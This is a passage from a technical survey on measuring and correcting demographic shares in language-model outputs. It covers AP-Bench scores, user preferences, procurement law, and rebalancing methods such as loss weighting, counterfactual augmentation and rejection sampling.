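Zheng and colleagues break the choice of a target into four commitments, which an evaluator has to make in order:

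1. Decide what the shares describe and for what purpose. They count the main characters that a model invents over many runs, and they assume general-purpose stories about present-day society.
2. Decide whose representation counts. The evaluator has to name a relationship, such as living in a country or holding a job, and explain why it matters for the stated purpose. They choose residence.
3. Decide how to divide the shares among those people. They give every resident equal weight, which is a separate decision from choosing residents in the first place.
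4. Choose the data and categories that turn the rule into numbers. They use censuses and surveys, and give no score where they find no suitable source.

This makes disagreements easier to locate. Someone who thinks a census undercounts migrants disputes the fourth commitment, while someone who prefers workforce figures disputes the second. The second is the most open to challenge, because borders and migration policy shape who lives in a country, much as hiring shapes who holds a job, so residence is not a neutral starting point. Zheng and colleagues accept this and base their preference on the stated purpose, so a developer with a different purpose could justify a different target.

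Even if a target is well justified, concluding that every deviation from it is unfair requires two more premises. The first is that unfairness is the distance between the model's long-run shares and the best-justified target. Anyone who cares mainly about a minimum level of visibility would reject this. The premise also leaves out how often a model mentions a characteristic. Two models with the same racial mix would count as equally fair even if one stated the character's race in every story and the other in one story out of ten.

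The second premise is that the measured score closely approximates that distance. The score uses a limited sample in place of the model's long-run behaviour, census data in place of the relevant population, and the arguments considered so far in place of every argument someone might make. Zheng and colleagues prove that the total error is at most the sum of the errors from these three substitutions if distance is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Generating more text reduces only the first error. They therefore report their results as distances from a stated target and do not call the models unfair.

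### AP-Bench

Zheng and colleagues applied these choices in a benchmark called AP-Bench. Six models each wrote 8,640 short texts in English, or 51,840 in total. The prompts covered 12 places, six occupations and two formats, a story and a character sketch, with 30 texts for each combination. Half of the prompts left the character's demographics open. The other half required the model to state the character's gender, race or ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation, without specifying any of them. The main scores come from these explicit prompts, because the models rarely mentioned race, religion or orientation otherwise.

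Another language model labelled the texts, using only explicit statements and never guessing from names. One of the researchers also labelled 432 texts by hand. Compared with those hand labels, the model had a precision of 0.905 (the fraction of its labels that were right) and a recall of 0.945 (the fraction of the hand labels that it found).

The table gives each model's divergence from the population on three characteristics, followed by the average. The last two columns show the results when the researchers compared the same texts with equal shares for each category instead of with the population. A "comparison" is one characteristic in one place, occupation and format.

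| Model | Race or ethnicity | Religion | Sexual orientation | Average | Average, equal categories | Typical change per comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 0.578 | 0.330 | 0.776 | 0.561 | 0.493 | 0.355 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.599 | 0.264 | 0.933 | 0.599 | 0.558 | 0.330 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.380 | 0.231 | 0.913 | 0.508 | 0.462 | 0.279 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.564 | 0.244 | 0.854 | 0.554 | 0.486 | 0.333 |
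| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.511 | 0.336 | 0.821 | 0.556 | 0.487 | 0.311 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 0.574 | 0.344 | 0.901 | 0.606 | 0.536 | 0.333 |

The gaps are larger than sampling noise alone would produce, since a model that matched the population exactly would have an average gap of about 0.03. The average excludes gender because censuses record sex, while the texts describe gender.

Sexual orientation has the highest scores. In the surveys that supplied the targets, 94% to 98% of people are heterosexual. A divergence of 0.776 means that the model's shares and the target overlap by at most 22%. So at most about a quarter of GPT-5.6's characters were heterosexual, and at most about 7% of Claude Sonnet 5's. The prompt probably contributed. Writers seldom mention that a character is heterosexual, so an instruction to state orientation may steer a model towards other orientations.

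Comparing the models' text with an equal split instead of the population lowered every model's average score by only 0.04 to 0.07, but individual scores changed by 0.28 to 0.36 on average, some up and some down. Scores can rise in a country like Egypt, where about 95% of residents are Muslim. A model that made every Egyptian character Muslim would score 0.02 against the population and 0.69 against an equal split among seven religious categories. Scores for sexual orientation fell because the equal split is closer than the population to what the models wrote.

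The choice of comparator can therefore decide whether a model passes. If scores up to 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 passed, swapping comparators would reverse the result for 13% to 40% of comparisons, depending on the model and threshold. Even a comparator weighted 80% to population and 20% to equal categories changed the order of two pairs of models.

The wording of the prompt also affects the share. In a separate test with nurses, engineers and chief executives in four places, women were 79% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's characters when the prompt did not mention gender, 48% when it included an instruction to state the gender, and 67% when it included an instruction to state all four characteristics. For Qwen3.7-Max, the share rose from 57% without a mention of gender to 79% and 86% respectively, although a change of hosting service may explain part of the rise. In an earlier trial of a DeepSeek model, women's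 share was 68% with English prompts and 43% with matching Chinese ones. The main AP-Bench scores therefore measure how models respond to explicit demographic instructions in English and are a poor guide to what the same models write by default.

### What users prefer

Richter, Krügel and Uhl (2026) asked 719 US participants what gender mix they found appropriate, in *Users prefer generative AI to reflect real over idealized gender proportions*. The experiment used images, not text. Participants first estimated the real gender mix of six categories: CEOs, firefighters, nurses, kindergartners, thieves and terrorists. They also answered nine unrelated questions, included to disguise the purpose. Each participant then saw 11 AI-generated images of one category, each showing ten people, with the number of women ranging from none to ten.

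On average, people preferred a mix close to the one they believed to be real. For firefighters, kindergartners and thieves, the average preference did not differ significantly from the average estimate. For CEOs, nurses and terrorists, the average preference was somewhat closer to an even split than the estimate was. Men and women answered similarly, as did people with more and less sexist attitudes.

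Individual answers varied more than the averages suggest. Of all participants, 26% chose exactly the mix they had estimated, and only 5% believed the real mix was uneven but chose an even split. Another 12% wanted the real majority to be a minority in the images. A further 14% wanted only the majority gender shown, perhaps because they were picturing a typical nurse or firefighter rather than the whole group. Most of the others favoured the majority gender, but by more or less than they had estimated.

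The results for CEOs fit the paper's title less well. Participants estimated that 20% of CEOs were women and preferred a share about 14 points higher, or roughly a third. Of the participants, 64% wanted more women than they thought there were. The 20% estimate was well below the official 33.0%, so a model that copied it would under-represent women even by the workforce standard. Participants may have been thinking of large companies, since Richter and colleagues note that women lead only about 10% of the Fortune 500. A developer who wants a model to reflect reality still has to choose which statistic to use.

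These preferences may not carry over to text. Participants could see the whole mix in each image, whereas someone who asks a chatbot for one story sees only one character. The study also covered only gender, in one country. Richter and colleagues say that users' preferences cannot determine what is ethically appropriate.

### What the law says

Neither of the two main legal texts on this question sets a target share. The first, the White House's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (July 2025), requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". It criticises "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs", among other practices, but does not define an unmanipulated share. If a developer lowered women's share of fictional chief executives from 77% to 33%, an agency could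 see that as manipulation or as the removal of it. The order permits ideological judgements only if users ask for them or can readily see them, and vendors can meet this requirement by disclosing system prompts, specifications or evaluations. A developer who sells to the government therefore has a practical reason to publish its target.

The order applies only to government purchases, and agencies are now putting it into effect. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) gave them until March 11, 2026 to update their procurement policies, and it expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it. The Department of Energy (2026) issued its own instructions in May. In October, the General Services Administration, a central purchasing agency, issued AI contract rules ahead of formal rulemaking (Will, 2026,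 *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The rules took effect on October 19 (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*), and the Pentagon issued guidance later that month (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). The privacy group EPIC had objected to a draft of the General Services Administration's rules, arguing that undefined principles would let an administration press developers to change their models for political reasons.

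The second text, the EU's AI Act, deals with data rather than output shares. Its rules for high-risk systems include detailed requirements for data governance, according to a 2025 amending proposal published by the Council of the EU. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments now in force have postponed the obligations for many of these systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the same new date. The amendments also widen the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias.

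## Can the fine-tuning data be rebalanced?

A developer who has chosen a target share for a group can change the fine-tuning data, or the weight of each example in training, to match that share. In theory this is enough, because fine-tuning makes a model imitate its data, but in practice the result depends on how many different texts about the group exist and whether the model learns general patterns or memorises individual texts.

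The share of women in the biography model's training data is unknown, but it was 7.4% in the model's output. As an illustration, if the same share held for its 700,000 training biographies, and everyone else were counted as a man, the data would contain 51,800 biographies of women and 648,200 of men.

### Collecting more text

To reach an even split by adding text, the developer would need another 596,400 biographies of women, but the count in *Wikigender* implies that English Wikipedia has only about 229,000 in total. Discarding men's biographies until the numbers matched would throw away 85% of the data.

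Gathering more text at random does not help either, because a group that is a minority in the source will still be a minority in a larger random sample (Shahbazi, Lin and colleagues, *Representation Bias in Data*, 2021). The developer has to search specifically for text about the group or pay people to write it.

Writers paid to create new training data can reproduce the skew. Dinan, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *Queens are Powerful too*, worked with a fantasy game for which crowdworkers had written short descriptions of 258 male characters, 159 female characters and 1,460 with no stated gender. The researchers asked for new characters, gave a female adventurer as an example and told writers to avoid stereotypes, but the writers still created three times as many male characters as female ones. The finished dataset has 151 new female characters and 120 new male ones, which suggests that the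 researchers left out most of the new male characters. They also had people rewrite existing characters as the opposite gender, and the final totals were 646 female and 608 male.

### Oversampling

Oversampling shows the model some of the existing texts more often. To make half of 700,000 training draws about women, the software would draw each woman's biography 6.76 times on average and each man's 0.54 times.

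Researchers often set these rates with a formula that has its own "temperature", τ, unrelated to the temperature used when generating text. If group i has nᵢ examples, the software draws from it with probability

nᵢ^(1/τ) ÷ Σⱼ nⱼ^(1/τ)

Women stay at 7.4% of the draws at τ = 1, but reach 38% at τ = 5 and 49% at τ = 100. A developer with an exact target can set the probabilities directly instead of using the formula.

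### Weighting the loss

The third method leaves the data alone and changes how much each example counts. In ordinary fine-tuning, the loss for a text is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives it, and training lowers the average loss. The weighted version is

L(θ) = (1/N) × Σᵢ wᵢ × [−ln p_θ(xᵢ)]

where θ stands for the model's parameters, xᵢ is one of the N training texts, and wᵢ is its importance weight. The weight is the group's target share divided by its share of the data. For a target of 50%, each woman's biography gets 0.50 ÷ 0.074, or 6.76, and each man's gets 0.50 ÷ 0.926, or 0.54. The average weight is still 1, because 0.074 × 6.76 + 0.926 × 0.54 = 1.

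| Women's share of the data | Weight for each woman's biography | Weight for each man's biography |
|---|---|---|
| 7.4% | 6.76 | 0.54 |
| 15.5% | 3.23 | 0.59 |
| 25% | 2.00 | 0.67 |
| 77% | 0.65 | 2.17 |

The last row shows that the same rule corrects an excess of women. A model that minimised the weighted loss exactly would write about women half the time and leave the distribution of texts within each group unchanged. Its output distribution would also be the closest to the original in KL divergence among all distributions with an even split.

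Oversampling and weighting have the same goal, since counting a text's loss twice is equivalent to including the text twice. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Upsample or Upweight?*, proved that the two are identical if each training step uses the whole dataset. Real training uses small random batches, where the methods differ. With weighting, a batch of 16 biographies has an average of 1.2 about women, and 29% of batches have none. When a woman's biography appears, it has a very large effect on that step. Oversampling puts about eight biographies of women in every batch, so the steps are steadier.

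Li and colleagues compared oversampling with weighting on languages rather than demographic groups. They trained a translation model on 56 million English–Czech sentence pairs and 600,000 English–Romanian ones. The size of the training steps varied less with oversampling (a variance of 0.62, against 2.25 with weighting), and the model learned faster. Given enough training, both methods reached the same loss. But in a similar experiment with French, heavy oversampling made the model overfit the Romanian text before it had finished learning French.

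One remedy used in machine translation is to oversample under-represented languages heavily at first and then return to the original proportions. This suits the aim of translating every language well, but it would be risky for a developer with a target share for each group, because the model would finish training on the skewed mix.

### Choosing the right weights

The weights depend on each group's share of the fine-tuning data, so a developer should not calculate them from the model's output. If women were really 15.5% of the biographies, weights of 6.76 for women's biographies and 0.54 for the rest would make women 70% of the weighted data.

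Balanced data may still produce unbalanced output. If women are 15.5% of the subjects in the training data but only 7.4% of those in the model's output, something in training or sampling has cut the odds that a subject is a woman from about 0.18 to 0.08. If the same proportional cut applied after rebalancing, balanced data would produce only 30% women. The cut might also disappear, for instance if it came from a sampling rule that favours whichever group is in the majority. The developer therefore has to train the model, measure the share of women in its output, and adjust the data weights if necessary.

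A single pair of weights can also produce an even split overall while leaving individual occupations badly skewed. The weights of 6.76 and 0.54 multiply the odds that a biography is about a woman by 12.5 in every occupation. If women were 1% of the footballers in the data, they would become 11%, and if they were 40% of the novelists, they would become 89%. To get an even split in each occupation, the developer has to calculate separate weights for each one. A female footballer's biography would then have a weight of 50 and a female novelist's a weight of 1.25. Weights as large as 50 make the model depend heavily on a few texts.

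### When the model does not inherit the share

The strongest evidence against weighting comes from classifiers. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, weighting one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, there was no clear relationship between the weights and that number. Networks with different weights agreed on 82% of test images on average, about as often as networks with the same weights but different random starting points (78%).

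The effect also faded when Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to judge whether two sentences had the same meaning. Xu, Ye and Ruan explained the fading mathematically in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021). *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a replication, broadly agreed with the original findings.

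Weighting training examples matters when a model has to accept more error on some examples to reduce it on others. A large classifier can get every training example right without this trade-off, so the weights have little effect. Penalizing large parameter values restored some of the effect, but how much the weights mattered then depended partly on the strength of the penalty.

When a model writes biographies from scratch, the weights still determine how it divides probability between women and men. All 700,000 training texts begin from the same blank start, and the probabilities of the possible continuations must add up to one, so the model can't give high probability to every biography at once. This argument is weaker when each training prompt is unique and has a single response, because a large model can then learn every response perfectly whatever its weight, much as a classifier can.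 Instruction tuning with a balanced set of responses to the same prompt avoids this problem. Byrd and Lipton did not test text generators, so the argument rests on the form of the loss.

Memorisation is a more serious problem for very rare groups. Suppose only ten of the 700,000 biographies are about non-binary people, and the target is 1%. Each would need a weight of 700, or 700 repetitions in every pass through the data. The model could then hit the target by reproducing those ten biographies, without learning to generate new ones about other non-binary people.

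*Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) found that the likelihood of a model regenerating a passage rises faster than the number of copies in its training data, so a passage that appears twice is more than twice as likely to be regenerated as one that appears once. A developer who oversamples a group should therefore check the group's share of the output, how many different people appear in it, and how much of the text about them matches the training data.

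### Getting the weights from a small reference set

The weights in the table require someone to label every training example by group. In *Fair Generative Modeling via Weak Supervision*, Choi, Grover and colleagues (2019) avoided this for images by estimating the weights for a generative model from a small dataset that already had the desired mix. This way of estimating the weights was their contribution, but weighting a sample to represent a different population is an old statistical technique, which they trace to a 1952 paper by Horvitz and Thompson.

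They trained a classifier to tell whether an image came from this reference set or from the large, skewed one. If c(x) is the probability it gives to the reference set, the weight is

w(x) = γ × c(x) ÷ (1 − c(x))

where γ corrects for the relative sizes of the two sets. Suppose the sets are the same size, so γ = 1, and women are 50% of the reference set and 90% of the skewed one. A man's face is then five times as common in the reference set. An ideal classifier that could see only gender would give it a c(x) of 0.83, which yields a weight of 5. A woman's face would get 0.56. These are the same weights that labels would have given.

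Choi and colleagues tried this on photographs of celebrities, with reference sets between 10% and 100% of the size of the skewed set. One batch of 100 generated faces had 52 women and 48 men, but the average result was less impressive. Compared with giving every image equal weight, weighting reduced the gap from the reference set by 49.3% when the skewed set was 90% women and by 23.9% when it was 80% women. Training on the reference set alone produced no recognisable faces, so the skewed data was still useful. Weighting slightly lowered image quality, and it reduced variety in features other than gender because the model learned the rarer group from fewer examples.

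A developer could apply the method to text, but the classifier would respond to every difference between the two sets. If the reference biographies were balanced by gender but mostly about living people, the weights would also favour living people. The developer would have to match the sets on period, occupation and length, or accept changes in those too.

### Rewriting texts with the group swapped

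Counterfactual augmentation creates new examples from existing ones. Software finds the words that reveal a person's gender, replaces them with their counterparts, and adds the rewritten text to the data. If it does this for every biography, women make up exactly half of the result, whatever their original share. They also make up half of every occupation, because each biography of a male footballer, for example, gets a copy about a female footballer. To keep the dataset the same size, a developer can replace texts instead of adding them. If 7.4% of the original biographies were about women, rewriting 46% of the men's biographies would raise that share to half.

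The simplest tools use lists of word pairs. Dinan and colleagues copied each dialogue that contained a gendered word and automatically swapped the gendered words in the copy. This helped somewhat, but it worked best when combined with the newly collected text and a method for controlling how many gendered words the model produced. They measured the balance of gendered words in dialogue, which is related to, but not the same as, the share of characters.

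Word lists produce errors because many words have no single counterpart. "Her" can correspond to either "his" or "him". *De-amplifying Bias from Differential Privacy in Language Model Fine-tuning* (Srivastava, Mardziel and colleagues, 2024) uses a list that pairs "governor" with "matron", which would change "governor of Texas" to "matron of Texas".

In *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*, Qian, Ross and colleagues (2022) trained a model to do the rewriting instead. They fine-tuned a 406-million-parameter language model on 98,583 pairs of original and rewritten passages, produced by crowdworkers and covering gender, race and age. The model takes a passage, a word that refers to a person, and the new group, and rewrites everything that depends on that word. In one example, the task was to change a woman to a man in a sentence about her bending over to kiss her friend's cheek. One word-list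 tool wrote "kiss him friends cheek" and another changed nothing, but the trained model correctly wrote "his". On a test set, its wording also overlapped more with human rewrites, scoring 86.7 out of 100, against 80.6 and 72.3 for the other tools.

Text with better grammar can still be false. In one example, the rewriter turned a passage about Queen Victoria into one about "King Victor", who complains to Lord Melbourne about living with his mother. Albert prepares to become the king's husband. The passage reads well, but Britain had no such king, and most of the surrounding history no longer makes sense. In an ordinary biography, "the first woman to win the prize" would become "the first man to win the prize".

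Qian and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest that software could recognise real people and leave them unchanged. For a model tuned on Wikipedia biographies, that would leave almost nothing to rewrite. The false statements matter a great deal if the model also answers questions about real people, but less if it is only meant to invent fictional ones.

The rewriting rule also affects each group's share. Qian and colleagues replaced passages instead of adding copies, and chose the new group at random from the groups other than the original one. If a developer applied this rule to the gender of every subject in data that started with 92.6% men, the result would be 46.3% women, 3.7% men and 50% people who were non-binary or had no stated gender. This would reverse the skew against women instead of removing it. The calculation does not describe Qian and colleagues' results, because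 their data contained many kinds of text and they also rewrote race and age.

They used the rewritten text to train a version of RoBERTa, a model that fills gaps in sentences. On one test, the share of comparisons showing gender bias fell from 36.1% to 19.9% when they trained on 16 gigabytes of text, but only from 40.6% to 35.7% with 160 gigabytes. Some scores for race and age got worse, and accuracy on standard language tasks hardly changed. None of these tests measured how often a model writes about each group.

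Later work has also tried removing gender from the text. In *From Showgirls to Performers*, Bartl and Leavy (2024) replaced gendered terms with neutral ones, such as "fireman" with "fire fighter", using a list of 692 pairs they had compiled. In one version they also replaced "he" and "she" with "they". Fine-tuning on this text generally reduced stereotyping in three models, including GPT-2. But it is a poor way to reach a target share of women, because it removes the words that show whether a text is about a woman. The model would probably produce more texts with no stated gender, but not necessarily more about women.

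### Private fine-tuning

Some developers who fine-tune on sensitive records use differential privacy, which limits how much a model can reveal about any one record. At each training step, the software caps the influence of every example and adds random noise. To test how this affects bias, Srivastava and colleagues fine-tuned DistilGPT2, a model with 82 million parameters, on Wikipedia articles with and without differential privacy.

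Private fine-tuning increased bias on all six gender measures. One of these comes close to measuring a share. The model continued 324 neutral prompts about professions, and the measure was how far the proportion of male words was from half. Another compared the toxicity of the model's text after prompts about women and after prompts about men. Average toxicity was higher after prompts about women, by 0.016 with ordinary fine-tuning and by 0.052 to 0.087 with private fine-tuning.

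The proposed explanation is that examples of less common patterns require larger changes to the model, so the cap removes more of what the model could have learned from them. Consistent with this, text with many female words produced larger training steps than text with many male words, and privacy widened the difference. However, the toxicity gap was smallest at the strongest of the three privacy settings in that comparison, where it should have been largest if privacy causes the bias.

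Adding text with 248 gendered words swapped reduced bias on every measure, both with and without privacy. The more of the data was augmented, the less bias privacy added. This correlation was strongest for the count of male and female words (−0.97) and weakest for sentiment (−0.28). In a supplementary experiment, the toxicity gap was 0.027 without privacy, 0.098 with privacy, and 0.065 with privacy and augmentation, so augmentation removed a little under half of the increase.

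Loss weighting would probably work less well than augmentation here. If an example's influence has already reached the cap, multiplying its loss by 6.76 makes no difference, because the software cuts the influence back to the cap. Augmentation avoids this limit by adding more examples.

### Putting the target into the loss

The methods so far change the mix of examples and rely on the model to reproduce it. In 2025, Shrestha and Srinivasan instead used a loss that trained the model directly towards target male and female shares for each profession. They placed gendered words and professions in template sentences, such as one stating a person's job, and calculated the predicted shares from the model's scores. The loss was half the KL divergence between the target and predicted shares, averaged over 225 professions.

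They mainly tested it on masked models, DistilBERT and two sizes of BERT, which fill gaps in sentences rather than write free text. The divergence fell by more than 98% on professions and templates the models had not seen in training when the target was an even split. The reduction was smaller when the target was US labour statistics. They designed an adaptive version of the loss for this harder case. It groups professions into mostly male, mostly female and balanced, then divides each group's loss by its own running average so that the group with the largest errors does not dominate. It also gives less weight to groups whose errors fluctuate.

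| Model | Simple loss: fall in divergence | Simple loss: rise in prediction error | Adaptive loss: fall in divergence | Adaptive loss: rise in prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 63.9% | 5–7% | 66.4% | 15–20% |
| BERT-base | 64.9% | 4–7% | 67.3% | 12–17% |
| BERT-large | 60.6% | 11–15% | 59.9% | 52–56% |

The adaptive loss brought little or no overall gain over the simple loss, and it damaged the models' ordinary predictions more. In some cases, though, its effect was more even across groups. In DistilBERT, for example, it reduced the divergence for mostly female professions by 57%, compared with 43% for the simple loss. Adding the usual gap-filling loss as a second objective limited the damage to 5–10% in the two smaller models and 21–28% in BERT-large, with overall reductions in divergence of 60–67%.

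Shrestha and Srinivasan also applied the adaptive loss to two Llama chat models, which do write free text. With labour statistics as the target, divergence fell by 50% to 62% for mostly male and mostly female professions, while prediction error rose by only 1% to 6%. These percentages make the correction sound larger than it is. For mostly male professions, the larger model's divergence fell from 0.181 to 0.069. In a job where 10% of workers are women, that is roughly equivalent to moving the predicted share of women from 50% to 32%, less than halfway to the target.

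The researchers scored template sentences and did not count the people in stories or biographies. Before any correction, both Llama models had a divergence of 0.002 or less from an even split, but audits have found much larger gaps in other chat models' free text. A model can rate "he" and "she" as almost equally likely in a short template and still choose one of them nearly every time in a story. A developer who uses this loss therefore still has to generate text and count the people in it.

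## Can outputs be corrected without retraining the model?

A developer can correct a group's share without changing the model by generating more texts than needed and keeping only some of them. The biography model writes about women 7.4% of the time, so discarding most of its other biographies brings women up to half of those kept. This works even on a model the developer cannot retrain. However, it means discarding anywhere from about six to nearly a thousand drafts for each one kept.

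### The closest distribution with the right share

In many distributions, half of the biographies are about women, including one that repeats a single woman's biography half the time. Khalifa and colleagues therefore look for the one with the smallest KL divergence from the base model, to keep as much of its fluency and variety as possible.

Let s be women's share of the base model's output and t the target share. A distribution p with the target share can differ from the base model a in how often it writes about women and in what it writes about each group. The KL divergence separates along the same lines:

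KL(p‖a) = t × ln(t/s) + (1 − t) × ln((1 − t)/(1 − s)) + t × D₁ + (1 − t) × D₀

D₁ is the divergence of p's texts about women from the base model's, and D₀ is the same quantity for all other texts. The terms with logarithms depend only on s and t, so they are the same for every distribution with the target share. D₁ and D₀ can't be negative, and each is zero only if the texts within that group keep their relative probabilities. The closest distribution therefore multiplies the probability of every text about a woman by t/s, and the probability of every other text by (1 − t)/(1 − s).

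For the biography model, these factors are 6.76 and 0.54, the same as the training weights for data with 7.4% women. If the model was three times as likely to write a certain female chemist's biography as a certain female swimmer's, it still is after the correction. For the same reason, any slant in how the model portrays women also remains.

Researchers usually write this result as an exponential tilt:

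p(x) = a(x) × e^(λφ(x)) ÷ Z

Here φ(x) is 1 if the text features a woman and 0 if not, and Z rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. For a yes-or-no feature like this, Smith and colleagues derive the tilt parameter directly:

λ = ln[t(1 − s) ÷ ((1 − t)s)]

Raising the share of women from 7.4% to 50% requires λ = ln 12.5, or about 2.53. If women are over-represented, λ is negative. Lowering their share from 77% to 50% requires a λ of −1.21.

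When D₁ and D₀ are zero, the divergence from the base model is the 0.65 nats per text calculated earlier. No distribution with 50% women is closer to this base model, so no method can do better, including retraining. If a retrained model reached 50% with a divergence of 2 nats, the other 1.35 would come from changes that the target did not require.

The relative probabilities within a group stay the same only if the feature is always 0 or 1. If the developer instead used the fraction of female pronouns, then at λ = 2.53 the probability of a text with 90% female pronouns would rise by a factor of about 2.1 relative to one with 60%, although both are about women.

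### Weighting, resampling and rejection

A developer who only wants to study the corrected distribution, for example to see how often its biographies mention awards, can keep all of the base model's texts and take weighted averages over them. Each text about a woman gets a weight w of 6.76, and each of the others gets 0.54. Uneven weights make these averages noisier. As a rule of thumb, a weighted batch gives averages about as precise as those from (Σw)² ÷ Σw² unweighted texts, which is about 27% of the batch's size here. The 20,480 texts that Khalifa and colleagues generated would be equivalent to about 5,600 unweighted texts.

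To produce a set of texts that anyone can use without weights, a developer can apply importance resampling:

1. Generate a batch of drafts from the base model.
2. Give each draft the weight e^(λφ(x)).
3. Pick drafts from the batch at random, with probability proportional to weight.

The batch has to be much larger than the number of texts wanted. If software picked 1,000 texts from 1,000 drafts, it would use each of the roughly 74 biographies of women nearly seven times. Small batches also miss the target. If the software picks one text from each batch of 10 drafts, women's share is 34%, mainly because 46% of those batches contain no biographies of women. With batches of 100, the share is about 48%.

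Rejection sampling avoids both problems by deciding on each draft separately:

1. Generate a draft x.
2. Calculate its acceptance probability, r(x) = P(x) ÷ (β × q(x)).
3. Draw a random number between 0 and 1. Keep the draft if the number is no larger than r(x), and otherwise discard it.
4. Repeat until there are enough texts.

P(x) is the tilted probability before rescaling, a(x) × e^(λφ(x)). q(x) is the probability of x under the model that writes the drafts, and β is a constant at least as large as the highest value of P(x)/q(x). When the base model writes the drafts, q(x) equals a(x), so P(x)/q(x) is e^(λφ(x)), which is 12.5 for a biography of a woman and 1 for any other. With β = 12.5, the software keeps every biography of a woman and 8% of the rest.

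The method keeps about 15% of drafts, or one in 6.8. The kept texts are independent of one another and follow the tilted distribution exactly, except for labelling errors. The developer needs each draft's label but not its probability, so the method suits a model that returns only text.

To raise a group's share of the texts from s to t, the software keeps a fraction s/t of the drafts. Correcting an excess often requires discarding fewer drafts. For example, to reduce the share of texts about women from 77% to 50%, the software keeps 30% of the drafts about women and all the others, which is 46% of all drafts.

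### Several targets at once

To change several shares at once, the developer gives each feature its own parameter, and the tilt multiplies a text's probability by e^(λ₁φ₁(x) + λ₂φ₂(x) + …). Khalifa and colleagues use a theorem from information theory to show that the closest distribution that meets the targets again has this form, or can be approximated as closely as desired by distributions that do.

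Because features overlap, there is usually no simple formula for the parameters. Software can estimate them from one batch of the base model's text:

1. Generate the batch and record the features of each text.
2. Set every λ to zero, and give each text the weight e^(λ₁φ₁(x) + λ₂φ₂(x) + …).
3. Calculate the weighted share of each feature.
4. Adjust the λs, recalculate the weights, and repeat until the weighted shares match the targets.

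Khalifa and colleagues stopped adjusting when the squared errors added up to less than 0.01. That is a loose standard, since it would accept a single share that was almost 10 percentage points off. Smith and colleagues instead look for the λs that maximise

λ₁t₁ + λ₂t₂ + … − ln(average weight)

where t₁, t₂ and so on are the targets. The maximum is at the point where the weighted shares equal the targets. The function is concave, so a standard solver can't get stuck at a lower peak.

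Adding targets can require much more computation. In *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs*, Eikema, Kruszewski and colleagues (2021) found that 7.5% of the biography model's texts were about women, 1.8% were about scientists, and 0.14% were about women scientists. To reach 50% women and 20% scientists, the tilt has to favour women by a factor of 12.2 and scientists by a factor of 13.4, and therefore women scientists by a factor of 164 over people who are neither.

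The KL divergence rises only from 0.65 to 0.96 nats, but the fraction of drafts that rejection sampling accepts falls from 15% to 1.4%. This fraction depends on the largest weight, even if very few texts have it. If the drafts were weighted instead, the effective sample size would still be about 10% of the batch. The tilt also raises the share of scientists among the women in the output from about 2% to 20%, although relative probabilities stay the same among women scientists and among other women.

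*disco* (Kruszewski, Rozen and Dymetman, 2023) presents an open-source toolkit that can fit one set of λs to a whole collection of prompts. The average over all the prompts then meets the target, but individual prompts may still miss it. Suppose the target is 50% women, a model makes 10% of engineers and 90% of nurses women, and half the prompts are about each job. The average is already 50%, so the fitted λ is zero and the outputs don't change. As with training weights, an even split in each job requires separate values, in this case a λ of 2.20 for engineers and −2.20 for nurses.

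### When no tilt works

Some targets contradict each other. For example, women can't appear in 20% of outputs if women scientists appear in 30%. A tilt also can't introduce a group that the base model never writes about, because multiplying a probability of zero leaves it at zero.

If every text must have a given feature, no finite λ is large enough, because a finite λ always leaves some probability on texts without it. The closest distribution then comes from discarding those texts. When features are redundant, as when a developer sets targets for both women and everyone else, many pairs of λs fit, but this is harmless because they all give the same distribution.

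A solution may also exist for the model but not for the batch that the developer uses to estimate λ. Smith and colleagues show that the targets must lie inside the range of averages that weighting the batch can produce. Suppose every biography must be about a scientist and half must be about women. A batch of 1,000 drafts from the base model has a 25% chance of containing no women scientists, in which case no weights can meet the targets.

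This failure becomes more likely as the number of features grows. Smith and colleagues simulated a model with many independent features, each with a share of 50%, and tried to raise all of them to 80%. Even with 100,000 samples, the batch usually had no solution when there were more than 30 features. This is probably because, by the rule of thumb for weighted batches, 100,000 samples are equivalent to only about ten at 30 features. Rejection sampling would be impractical at that point, since it would take 1.3 million drafts to keep one text. When Smith and colleagues calibrated models that design proteins, they had to cut the number of constraints from 99 to 15 before a batch of 2,500 samples had a solution.

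### Quasi-rejection sampling

A developer can discard fewer drafts by sampling them from a model that is already closer to the target, such as a model trained to imitate the tilt, or the base model with a prompt that makes the rare group more likely. The ratio P(x)/q(x) then varies from text to text, and the developer usually doesn't know its highest value, so they can't safely choose β for ordinary rejection sampling.

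Rejection sampling doesn't work when the ratio of target probability to draft probability has no upper limit. Eikema and colleagues give an example with random counts instead of text. The target is a Poisson distribution with a mean of 11, and the drafts come from one with a mean of 10, so the ratio grows without limit as the count rises.

Their solution, quasi-rejection sampling, lets the developer choose any positive β and caps the acceptance probability at 1:

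r(x) = min(1, P(x) ÷ (β × q(x)))

The other steps are the same as in rejection sampling. Texts whose ratio is above β are always accepted, but the drafts include them so rarely that they still appear less often than they should. A higher β reduces this error but also lowers the acceptance rate. In the Poisson example, the total variation distance from the target was below 0.0001 when a quarter of the draws were accepted.

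The table applies the formula to the simple case of raising women's share from 7.4% to 50%, with drafts from the base model.

| β | Women's texts kept | Other texts kept | All drafts kept | Women's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
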